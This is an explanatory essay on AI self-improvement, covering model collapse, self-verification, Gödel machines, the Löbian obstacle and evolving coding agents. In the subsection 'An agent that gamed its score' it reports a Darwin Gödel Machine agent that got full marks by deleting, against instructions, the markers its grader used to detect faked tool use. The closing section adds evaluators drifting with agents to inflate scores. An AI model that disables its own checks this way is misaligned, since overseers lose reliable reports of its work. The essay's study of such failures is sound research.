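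A small change to a model may be harder to find than to store. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes a method for producing a change of only a few kilobytes. Pass-or-fail rewards often give poor results when training can adjust so few numbers, so the method first trains a teacher model without that restriction. The teacher then gives a small student model feedback on every token.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why reinforcement learning works at all, given these figures. Part of the explanation is that some bits are more useful than others. Ord notes that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the text on the internet is of little use to anyone. The rest is probably the model's existing knowledge. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, which provided at most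 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. That is very little for learning mathematics from nothing, but it could be plenty for teaching a model when to use methods it has already seen in text.

### Why informed design needs fewer trials

Suppose that a new training method involves 20 yes-or-no design choices, and that only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations works. The number of trials depends on what the designer knows and what each trial reports:

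| Known in advance | What a trial reports | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether all 20 choices are right | About 524,000 on average |
| Nothing | Whether each choice is right | 1 |
| 15 of the 20 choices | Whether all 20 choices are right | About 16 on average |

Each of the three designers needs 20 bits in total. The first trial in the top row provides only about 0.00002 bits, because failure is almost certain. The Avida populations rewarded only for the function EQU likewise gained very little information from each trial. An ideal yes-or-no test would rule out half of the remaining combinations each time and find the right one in 20 trials, but few real tests do this.

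Knowing 15 of the choices leaves only 32 combinations, so the same test becomes more than 30,000 times as efficient. A little prior knowledge can therefore save many trials. But if the designer is wrong about even one of the 15 choices, none of the 32 combinations works.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a related result for language models. When a reward depends only on the final outcome, in the worst case any method of further training may need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the original model. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will soon produce a success to learn from, but a model that solves it once in a trillion attempts probably never will.

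Acquiring prior knowledge also takes work, but someone has usually done that work already. A language model gets most of its knowledge from text, which includes the results of centuries of experiments, and its successors can train on the same text without repeating the experiments. Organisms also inherit the information that selection has already put into their genomes. But a designer can use old results to decide what to try next, whereas a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful.

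This advantage shrinks on questions that existing knowledge does not answer. If an AI system has used everything in the literature to narrow a design to 32 candidates, the last five bits have to come from new computation or new experiments. It can learn more from each experiment by picking one whose outcome it cannot predict, which is part of what researchers call research judgement. It can also run experiments in parallel. If each trial takes a month and reports only success or failure, testing the 32 candidates one at a time takes about 16 months on average, while testing them all at once takes one month if there are enough chips.

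## What happens when models train on their own outputs

In self-training, a model learns from text that it or its predecessor wrote. This text is plentiful, since a language model can write millions of pages in a month. Whether self-training can produce a better successor depends mainly on what happens to the text before training. In the simplest case, pure imitation, the successor trains on everything its predecessor wrote, unaltered.

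### The best result of pure imitation is a copy

A model's distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible outputs. Suppose a model answers a certain question with 7 in 60% of attempts, 8 in 30% and 9 in 10%, and the right answer is 7. Its successor trains on a very large number of these answers. Standard training minimises the loss, the average number of bits the successor needs to encode each answer. If $Q$ is the old model's distribution and $R$ the successor's, the loss is

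$$H(Q,R) = H(Q) + D(Q\|R), \qquad D(Q\|R) = \sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{R(x)}.$$

The first term is the entropy of the old model's answers, which does not depend on the successor. The second term is never negative and is zero only when $R = Q$, so the loss is lowest when the successor is an exact copy of the old model.

In the example, an exact copy has a loss of about 1.30 bits per answer. A better successor, which answers 7 in 90% of attempts and 8 and 9 in 5% each, has a loss of about 1.82 bits, so training would push it back towards its predecessor's mistakes. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) bases a broader argument about self-improvement on this result.

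The result does not rule out a successor that has the same distribution but is smaller or faster, which could make it more capable when time is short. It also applies only if the predecessor produced its answers in the same way as the successor will. AlphaZero's network, for example, trains on moves that a search has improved, so it does not merely imitate itself.

### Each round of sampling loses diversity

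A real successor sees only a finite number of examples, $N$. Let $G_t$ be the diversity of model number $t$, defined as the probability that two of its answers differ. In the example, this is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. Suppose that each successor exactly reproduces the proportions in its $N$ examples. Two of its answers then trace back to the same example with probability $1/N$, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they trace back to two separate answers from the predecessor, which differ with probability $G_t$. On average, therefore,

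$$G_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) G_t.$$

With 100 examples per round, about 37% of the diversity remains after 100 rounds, because $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. With a million examples per round, 0.01% is lost over 100 rounds, and losing half would take about 693,000 rounds. Population geneticists use the same formula for genetic drift, the random loss of variants in a population without selection.

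Rare answers tend to disappear first. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 100 examples about 37% of the time, and a successor trained only on those examples will never produce it. But drift does not favour wrong answers over right ones. The loop in the example eventually settles on a single answer, which is 7 with probability 60%, 8 with probability 30% and 9 with probability 10%. Average accuracy stays at 60%, but the loop loses the variety of answers that selection could have used.

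### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied this process in real models. They found that models degrade when generated data pollute the training data of later generations, which they call "model collapse". A model first loses information about rare events, and later its outputs barely resemble the original data. The main cause is that each model trains on a finite sample. Errors also arise because a network may be unable to represent the true distribution, and because training may not find the best weights.

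Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, which they first trained further on Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the training set, the resulting model predicted the next 64, and these predictions formed an artificial data set of the same size for training the next generation. The researchers measured the models' perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, on real text. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. When they included a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

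Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when the old data is kept. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size to train the next model. Error rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference, because models still got worse when they trained on equally large collections of purely generated stories.

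GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories, so the data that stabilised the loop had to come from outside it, but not necessarily from people. Accumulating data worked less well for a model that generates images of faces. Its error still grew, though slowly, and it stopped producing details such as glasses.

Keeping old data prevents a runaway decline but does not by itself make successors better. In the simplified linear models that Gerstgrasser and colleagues analyse, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace old data, but stays below a fixed limit if data accumulate.

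### How much outside data is enough?

In January 2026, Zenil argued that self-training must end in decline as the share of outside data approaches zero, but a September 2026 revision withdrew the claim that decline is inevitable and called the earlier claims "too strong". The January version argued that diversity would shrink and the model's picture of the world would drift at random without enough outside data to correct it. Zenil held that autonomous self-improvement requires the share of outside data to approach zero, and concluded that it would lead to an "implosion". The same argument applied to several models trained on one another's outputs, since as a group they would still be learning only from themselves.

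A short calculation shows why. Let $P$ be the true distribution, $Q_t$ the distribution of model number $t$, and $\alpha_t$ the share of outside data in round $t$, counting from zero. If each successor reproduces its training mixture exactly, then

$$Q_{t+1} - P = (1-\alpha_t)(Q_t - P).$$

Each round therefore multiplies the remaining gap between model and truth by $1-\alpha_t$. Zenil's revision considers two schedules in which the share of outside data vanishes:

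| Share of outside data | First three rounds | Gap left after $t$ rounds | After 99 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(t+2)$ | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | $\frac{1}{t+1}$ | 1% | 0 |
| $1/(t+2)^2$ | 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 | $\frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$ | 50.5% | 50% |

In the first schedule, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on. Each numerator cancels the previous denominator, which leaves $1/(t+1)$. In the second, the product is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on, which never falls below one half. In general, the gap closes completely if the shares add up to infinity, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does. The second schedule's shares, 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, add up to only about 0.64, so part of the original error always remains.

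This calculation assumes that every model copies its training mixture perfectly. If each model makes a new random error of the same typical size, even the first schedule fails, because errors accumulate faster than the shrinking share of outside data can correct them. The January argument about drift therefore still applies to a loop that discards its old data and trains each model on a new sample of fixed size.

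Keeping the old data makes random errors shrink as the collection grows. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse this case for a model that estimates the average and spread of normally distributed data. Each round adds a batch that mixes real and generated examples, and the model cannot tell which is which. They prove that the estimates converge to the truth if and only if

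$$\sum_t (\text{real share of batch } t) \times (\text{batch } t\text{'s share of all data so far}) = \infty.$$

With batches of equal size, the second factor shrinks like $1/t$. If the real share is also $1/t$, the terms shrink like $1/t^2$ and have a finite sum, so the share is too small. A real share of $1/\ln t$ also tends to zero, but slowly enough for the sum to diverge. The counterpart of the $1/t$ share works in Zenil's calculation because there it applies to the whole training set, not only to the newest batch.

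Convergence can be extremely slow when most of the data is generated. If less than half of each new batch is generated, halving the squared error of the estimated average takes about twice as much data, the same as with purely real data. At 90% generated data it takes 32 times as much, and at 99% about $10^{15}$ times as much. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image model repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Every later version was better than the first when each batch included some real images, but none was when the batches were entirely generated. When most but not all of the new images were generated, the model eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict.

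Other results look less encouraging. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a model can stop benefiting from more data when as little as 0.1% of its training data is generated, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model's outputs gradually became more scattered at a mixing share of 0.1, which supplied too little fresh data.

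These findings seem to conflict partly because researchers define collapse differently. Some use the word when a model stops improving, while others reserve it for errors that grow without limit. The source of the generated data also matters. A fixed, flawed generator repeats the same mistakes however much data it produces, but the generator in Turgeman and Tirer's loop improves as real data arrive.

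### Filtering changes what the successor copies

Another remedy is to filter the generated data before training. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of the right answers in the example and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 48 right and 16 wrong ones remain, so 75% of the filtered answers are right. The successor still copies its training data, but those data are now more accurate than its predecessor's unfiltered answers. As Zenil points out in the revision, the improvement comes from the selection, and an account of how the system learns should include it.

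In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) show that a model can generate many good answers that it fails to select. They trained a small network on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices, a standard problem in algebra. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of the matrices. When it generated 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of them. But the candidate to which the network assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%.

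The researchers then trained new networks on the first network's answers. Without a filter, the new network was worse than the original, even with 10 million answers to train on. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. A filter that kept all the right answers and about half of the wrong ones produced a network that roughly matched the original.

A more capable model is not necessarily a better filter. In a second experiment, the language model Llama-2 wrote summaries of news articles. Training on the summaries that Llama-2 itself selected produced a better model. The newer Llama-3 wrote better summaries, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. Feng and colleagues point out that Llama-2 chose from a larger pool of articles than it had originally trained on, so some new information came from the articles.

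In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), Yi, Liu and colleagues tested filtering over many rounds. They trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own images. Without a filter, the digits became unrecognisable. With an outside checker that only accepted or rejected each image, they became about as sharp as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real digits.

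Yi and colleagues also prove, for a simple statistical model, that this process converges to the checker's own estimate. If the checker is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. A stricter checker changes how fast the model converges but not what it converges to.

Correcting bad examples can work as well as discarding them. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) describes a training loop that applies expert rules to each generated sample before reusing it.

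### When a model can check its own answers

An outside checker brings in outside information. A model can also filter its own answers, but this helps only if it is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the benefit the generation–verification gap and defines it as the accuracy of the answers that pass the model's own check, minus the accuracy of all its answers. In the example above, the gap would be 75 − 60 = 15 percentage points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, it would be zero.

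Song and colleagues measured this gap by having models answer each question 128 times and judge every answer. The results depended heavily on the task and the model:

- **School mathematics.** Small models gained nothing from their own checks with nearly all methods. Among larger models, those that had used more computing power in their initial training removed a larger share of their errors, at least with the more reliable methods of checking.
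- **Trivia.** The gap was below one percentage point for every model. If a model does not know a fact, it usually cannot recognise it either.
- **Sudoku on a 4-by-4 grid.** Only the largest models benefited. Qwen-2 with 72 billion weights solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this to 25.8%. Smaller models could not check a solution reliably, although checking a sudoku is much easier than solving one.

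The gap shrinks when a model trains on its own filtered answers. In models with 7 to 72 billion weights, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. One reason is that a checker that judges the same answer the same way every time removes everything it objects to in the first round, so the remaining mistakes are ones it accepts. The models' answers also became less varied. After training, the models solved more problems than before when they had only a few attempts at each, but fewer when they had many, probably because the filter had discarded some rare correct answers.

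The trivia result does not always hold. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. All the models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and more training usually closed the gap. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on the stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers they could recall. A model can therefore use its own checks to recover a fact it can confirm but not yet state, provided the fact was in its training data.

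A model's checks can also be wrong in ways that more filtering would reinforce. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but often still confirmed the old one. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to favour their own outputs, and that their answers can get worse when they revise them without outside feedback.

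*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found the same problem in a model with one billion weights, which often changed correct solutions into wrong ones. Models with at least 12 billion weights came closer to matching the results of training with the true answers. A model with four billion weights taught itself to solve logic puzzles about two or three people more reliably, but without the true answers it could not progress to puzzles about six to eight people.

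Filtering also fails if every candidate is wrong, but a check can still show why an answer failed. The method in *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) uses this evidence to write new candidates. On programming problems where all five first attempts were wrong, it found a correct solution in 15.38% of cases with the Gemma model and 3.26% with Qwen.

### Working without people or without correction

Zenil's January version treated a system that no longer needs people as one that no longer receives outside data. The September revision separates working without people from working without correction. The rules of chess, for example, corrected AlphaZero without any human help. Conversely, people could supervise every step of a training loop and correct nothing, if they approved whatever the model wrote. This distinction gives three kinds of loop, all of which can run without people:

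| Loop | What decides what the successor learns | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Nothing, because it copies all outputs | At best a copy, with gradual loss of diversity |
| Self-checking | The model's own judgement | Gains until its judgement finds nothing more to remove |
| Outside correction | New data, experiments, known answers, or fixed rules and proof checkers | Gains for as long as the correction remains accurate and informative |

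Model collapse is strong evidence that the first kind of loop is a poor way to build better successors. It is much weaker evidence against current self-improving systems, because few of them work that way. STaR, for example, relies on known answers. Zhang and colleagues note that even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, depends on outside benchmarks to decide which versions to keep.

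The January version already made an exception for game engines and compilers, which can check results exactly. It argued that no perfect checker exists for open-ended work in language or the physical world. This is probably true, but the experiments with eigenvalues and handwritten digits show that training with an imperfect checker can still produce a better successor. The bias Yi and colleagues describe would then limit the improvement, unless new evidence also corrects the checker.

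## How a system can tell that a successor is better

A biased checker limits how far a model can improve. A valid proof from true axioms has no such bias, because its conclusion is always true. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) therefore describes a system that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs. One acts in the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. The goal is usually to maximise the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

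$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ is the present, $T$ is the end of the machine's life, and $s$ and $Env$ are the current states of the machine and its environment. A rewrite happens as follows:

1. The engineers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the rewards and costs, and whatever they know about the environment.
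2. The proof searcher runs short programs that build proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic, so no false step can get in.
3. These programs also write candidate rewrites.
4. The searcher looks for a proof that making a certain rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
5. If it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

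The comparison in step 4 is strict because a machine that leaves its code alone can still find a better rewrite later. Suppose the machine earns a point for every list it sorts, sorts 100 lists an hour and has 1,000 hours left. One rewrite would double its speed but delete the proof searcher, earning 200,000 points in total. If the machine would otherwise find a rewrite that triples its speed ten hours later, waiting would earn 1,000 + 297,000 = 298,000 points. The statement it must prove before making the first rewrite is then false, so it cannot prove it from true axioms. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and utility function.

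If the axioms misdescribe the environment, even a flawless proof can lead the system to make a harmful rewrite. For a language model, the theorem would have to connect billions of weights to something like success at fixing software bugs, and nobody knows how to prove that.

### No procedure recognises every improvement

Even with unlimited time, no general procedure can decide whether one program improves on another. For any program $H$, we can build a successor that first runs $H$. If $H$ stops, the successor then solves a problem that the old system could not. If $H$ runs forever, the successor never answers anything. The successor is better exactly when $H$ stops, so a procedure that could always decide whether a successor is better would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable.

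This result covers all possible programs with no time limit. Given 100 tasks and a limit of one hour per task, anyone can find out which of two programs solves more by running both. Many particular improvements can also be proved. Merge sort, for example, provably needs at most about 20 million comparisons to sort a million items, while insertion sort needs about 250 billion on average. The comparison is difficult when programs are too complicated for a proof and have too many possible inputs to test. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has more than $10^{38}$ possible inputs.

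### The Löbian obstacle

A different problem arises if the successor will also act on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

Suppose a robot presses a button only after it has proved, in a logical system $T$, that the button is safe. It considers building a faster robot that follows the same rule with the same $T$. The new robot will face buttons that the old one has never examined, so the old robot needs the general principle that whenever $T$ proves a button is safe, the button is safe. Anyone who believes the axioms of $T$ would accept this principle, but $T$ cannot prove it.

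The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$", then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. So if $T$ proved the principle for every button, it would also prove that every button is safe, including the dangerous ones. Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

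1. Suppose $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$".
2. Add "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ as a new axiom. The enlarged system then proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$.
3. If $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, the new axiom causes no contradiction. The enlarged system can follow this argument, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. "$\varphi$ is false" therefore contradicts $T$, which means that $T$ proves $\varphi$.

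A successor with a stronger logic than $T$ is no easier to approve, because its proofs include all those of $T$. The old robot can, however, approve a successor whose logic is weaker than its own. If it uses $T$ plus an axiom that the proofs of $T$ are reliable, it can approve a successor that uses $T$ alone. But that successor can approve only a successor with a still weaker logic, so if the first robot starts with 100 such axioms, each added on top of the last, its line of successors runs out of them after 100 generations.

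Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to keep the chain from running out, but they thought these only partly solved the underlying puzzle, and their extension to uncertain environments was crude. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) replaces proofs with probabilities that an algorithm revises as it computes. The algorithm learns to trust its own later probabilities, but it is far too slow to use. A simpler solution is for the old robot to check each of the new robot's proofs before the new robot acts, though this loses some of the speed. The obstacle also does not arise when the old robot can verify the successor's behaviour directly, as with a faster sorting routine.

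These results limit what a system can certify in advance, but they do not stop it from building a better successor. People improve AI systems all the time without proving that their changes help. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess without a proof that any version of its network was better than the last. Schmidhuber acknowledges that his machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, but he seems wrong to dismiss this worry on the grounds that people could not do much without a proof either.

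### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model never changes, so every successor is a new scaffold. The system repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
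2. Another language model reads the records of the parent's failures and suggests one improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement.
4. The new agent takes a programming test. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n},$$

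where $\alpha$ is its score between 0 and 1 and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that scores only 0.3 but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent.

The researchers used two tests. SWE-bench consists of problems from real software projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. Each run produced 80 new agents:

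| Version | Best score on SWE-bench | Best score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most informative about recursion. On SWE-bench, the starting agent's edits alone were enough to gain 19 of the 30 points, so those points did not require agents to get better at editing agents. The other 11 suggest that better coding agents also make better edits. On Polyglot, the full system averaged 40.7% over three repeats, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance probably does not explain its lead there. But the full system also used more computing power, and its SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, compared with about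 $10,000 for the version in which the starting agent made every edit.

The archive mattered even more, because a system that kept only improvements would have lost the line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench. Two of that agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, much as some of the mutations that led to EQU in Avida were harmful.

The changes were useful but modest. Agents learned to replace a single piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. Some of these gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the evolved agent raised the scores of two other models by just over one point. Its own score on all of Polyglot was 30.7%, lower than its 38.0% on the 50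 tasks that had guided the search.

#### An agent that gamed its score

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it had not. The scaffold added hidden markers to the record of every real tool use, and the scoring program counted any marker in the model's own text as a sign of faked tool use. One agent partly reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got full marks after only two rounds of editing by deleting the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still fake tool use, but the scoring program could no longer detect it.

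Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when agents could see the code. A loop that selects for scores will keep a trick like this as readily as a real improvement, unless someone checks how the agent got its score.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore picks parents by the results of their whole clade, which means an agent and all its descendants. If the clade of agent $a$ has passed $S$ tests and failed $F$, its score is

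$$CMP(a) = \frac{S}{S+F}.$$

CMP stands for "clade metaproductivity". Suppose agent A passes 50 tests out of 100, but its two children pass only 20 each. Agent B passes 40, and its children pass 50 and 60. A's clade, meaning A and its children, has passed 90 of 300 tests, or 30%, and B's has passed 150 of 300, or 50%. The Huxley machine would favour B as a parent even though A itself scored higher. It also adds some randomness to its choices, so it sometimes tries clades with few results.

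According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew every agent's true CMP could do what a Gödel machine does. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the method as an approximation to that ideal. A real system has to estimate CMP from a limited number of tests, so the approximation is only as good as those estimates.

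### Does the improver improve?

In the Darwin machine, the step that suggests improvements is fixed and specific to programming. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable too. A "hyperagent" is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits both parts.

They then tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving other agents. They first let hyperagents develop on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. They then froze the meta agents and gave each one 50 attempts to build an agent for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from zero by these amounts:

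| Carried over from the earlier tasks | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This comes close to a direct test of recursive self-improvement. Nearly all of the gain came from the meta agent, which had added tools for tracking scores across generations and a memory of what had worked. In one note, it recorded that a recent change had overcorrected the paper reviewer, which then accepted 94% of papers.

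The gain from 0 to 0.63 is less impressive than it looks. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. A human-built grader scored 0.67 on the same test. When the researchers instead let hyperagents keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experience may therefore have given them a head start without raising the score they could eventually reach. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating or unbounded improvement. The language model, the tasks, the tests and the method of choosing parents all stayed fixed.

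In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to optimisation algorithms, which search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. A task agent edits the algorithm, and a hyper agent edits both the task agent's instructions and its own. The score is the fraction of the distance from the starting point to the optimum that the algorithm covers.

The score rose from 0.877 to 0.920 after four steps, then did not improve until step 63, when it jumped to 0.971. At that step, the hyper agent rewrote its own instructions so that it would check earlier edits for genuinely new ideas, then told the task agent to combine different kinds of search. The final algorithm averaged 0.967 on functions that the researchers had held back, compared with 0.894 for the best human-designed algorithm.

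The hyper agent edits itself, but this rise in scores does not show that it became better at improving algorithms. More attempts by an unchanged hyper agent might have led to the same result. A test like the one with the frozen meta agents would give much stronger evidence.

Lu describes Dream-RSI, a system that improves only its search strategy, by replaying the history of its earlier discoveries. The coding agent that does the work stays the same.

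### Why a fixed test stops helping

A test can improve abilities that it does not measure. The Darwin machine's best agent from SWE-bench also did better on Polyglot, which it had never seen. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, therefore slightly overstates the problem when he calls the test "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past" in the university's *The Red Queen hypothesis*. But once all the candidates have learned what a test measures, it can no longer guide the search, just as Avida's programs had nothing to gain from a tenth logical operation.

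A test can become uninformative long before any agent gets full marks. Suppose two agents can solve 50% and 55% of all problems of a certain kind, and each takes a test of 60 problems. If their results are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 9 points, so the test can't reliably detect the 5-point advantage. For that advantage to be twice the standard error, each agent would have to take about 800 problems. The cost of recognising an improvement rises steeply as the improvement gets smaller. A one-point advantage would require about 20,000 problems per agent. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench problems cost about $350 for the Darwin machine, and at that price 20,000 problems would cost about $117,000 per agent.

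Picking the highest score adds a further error. If 80 agents can each solve exactly half of the problems, the best of them will score about 66% on a 60-problem test. The search would appear to have gained 16 points, although no agent is better than the others. Researchers therefore check the winner on problems not used in the search.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues saw such a plateau in long searches with a fixed evaluator. After a while, all the candidates looked about equally good, so the search had no useful signal. The fixed evaluator may cause a plateau, but so may the underlying model, which limits what a new scaffold can achieve. Changing the evaluator while keeping the model the same can help separate the two explanations.

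### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, did this by letting evaluators evolve together with the agents they judge. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do too. The search runs in periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one evaluator stays frozen and grades all the agents, so their scores are comparable.
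2. Meanwhile, the search also produces new evaluators. It scores them on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on the anchor.
4. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and grades agents again as needed.

To be cautious, the system compares evaluators in step 3 by a value that each one's true accuracy probably exceeds, rather than by average accuracy. With a 5% risk of error, this value is about 0.73 for an evaluator that judges 18 of 20 examples correctly and about 0.80 for one that judges 170 of 200 correctly. The system ranks the second higher, despite its lower average, because it was tested on more examples.

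Erasing the old scores was essential. In a control run that kept them, a new evaluator hardly changed the agents' ranking. But grading everything again takes a lot of computation, so the evaluator is replaced less often as the search goes on. If the gap between replacements doubles each time, a search with 1,000 evaluations needs at most 2,000 repeats. Replacing the evaluator after every evaluation could require about 500,000.

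The researchers compared this system with a version of the hyperagents that used the Huxley machine's search and a fixed evaluator:

| Task | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen, best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Software problems (DeepSWE), share solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Programming exercises (Polyglot), share solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Research papers, share that AI reviewers accepted | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Olympiad proofs, average mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

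In the two programming tasks, the system kept the ordinary tests and added an AI code reviewer as a second judge. On DeepSWE, the search with a fixed evaluator and the Red Queen search did about equally well at first. The fixed search then found no better agent for the rest of its run, while the Red Queen search kept improving. Both used the same model, GPT-6 Astra, so the model's ability cannot fully explain the plateau. The fixed search stalled with a quarter of the held-out problems unsolved, so it had not run out of problems. It may have lacked a signal about which failing agents were close to a solution.

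The same approach can change the task instead of the judge. In the robot experiment, the Red Queen search put larger and larger obstacles in front of a robot that was learning to walk. The agents then had to design a reward for jumping, a task they had never practised. All five searches with obstacles led to a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them.

The results for proofs are weaker than they appear in the table. The standard errors are about 0.4 marks, and the best agent used four times as much compute as the fixed-evaluator search. With 1.8 times as much, the Red Queen agent also scored 3.73. A human-built system for Olympiad problems still earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of proofs compared with 48.3%.

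### When the evaluator drifts

A changing evaluator creates a new risk. It and the agent can agree more and more, so that scores keep rising while real quality stays the same or falls.

The anchor is meant to prevent this. Suppose every evaluator's estimated accuracy on the anchor is within $\eta$ of its true accuracy. A replacement can then lower the true accuracy by at most $2\eta$, because the system could overrate the new evaluator by $\eta$ and underrate the old one by $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 2 percentage points, one replacement lowers it by at most 4 points. This guarantee covers only examples like those in the anchor. A reviewer that judges human papers well may still fail on papers that an AI system has written to get a high score from it.

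The best Red Queen prover outscored the system that people built only when the graders included one that had evolved alongside the prover. With all three graders, the prover averaged 4.33 marks and the human-built system averaged 4.07. Without that grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. The Red Queen prover still beat the fixed-evaluator prover, which scored 3.60.

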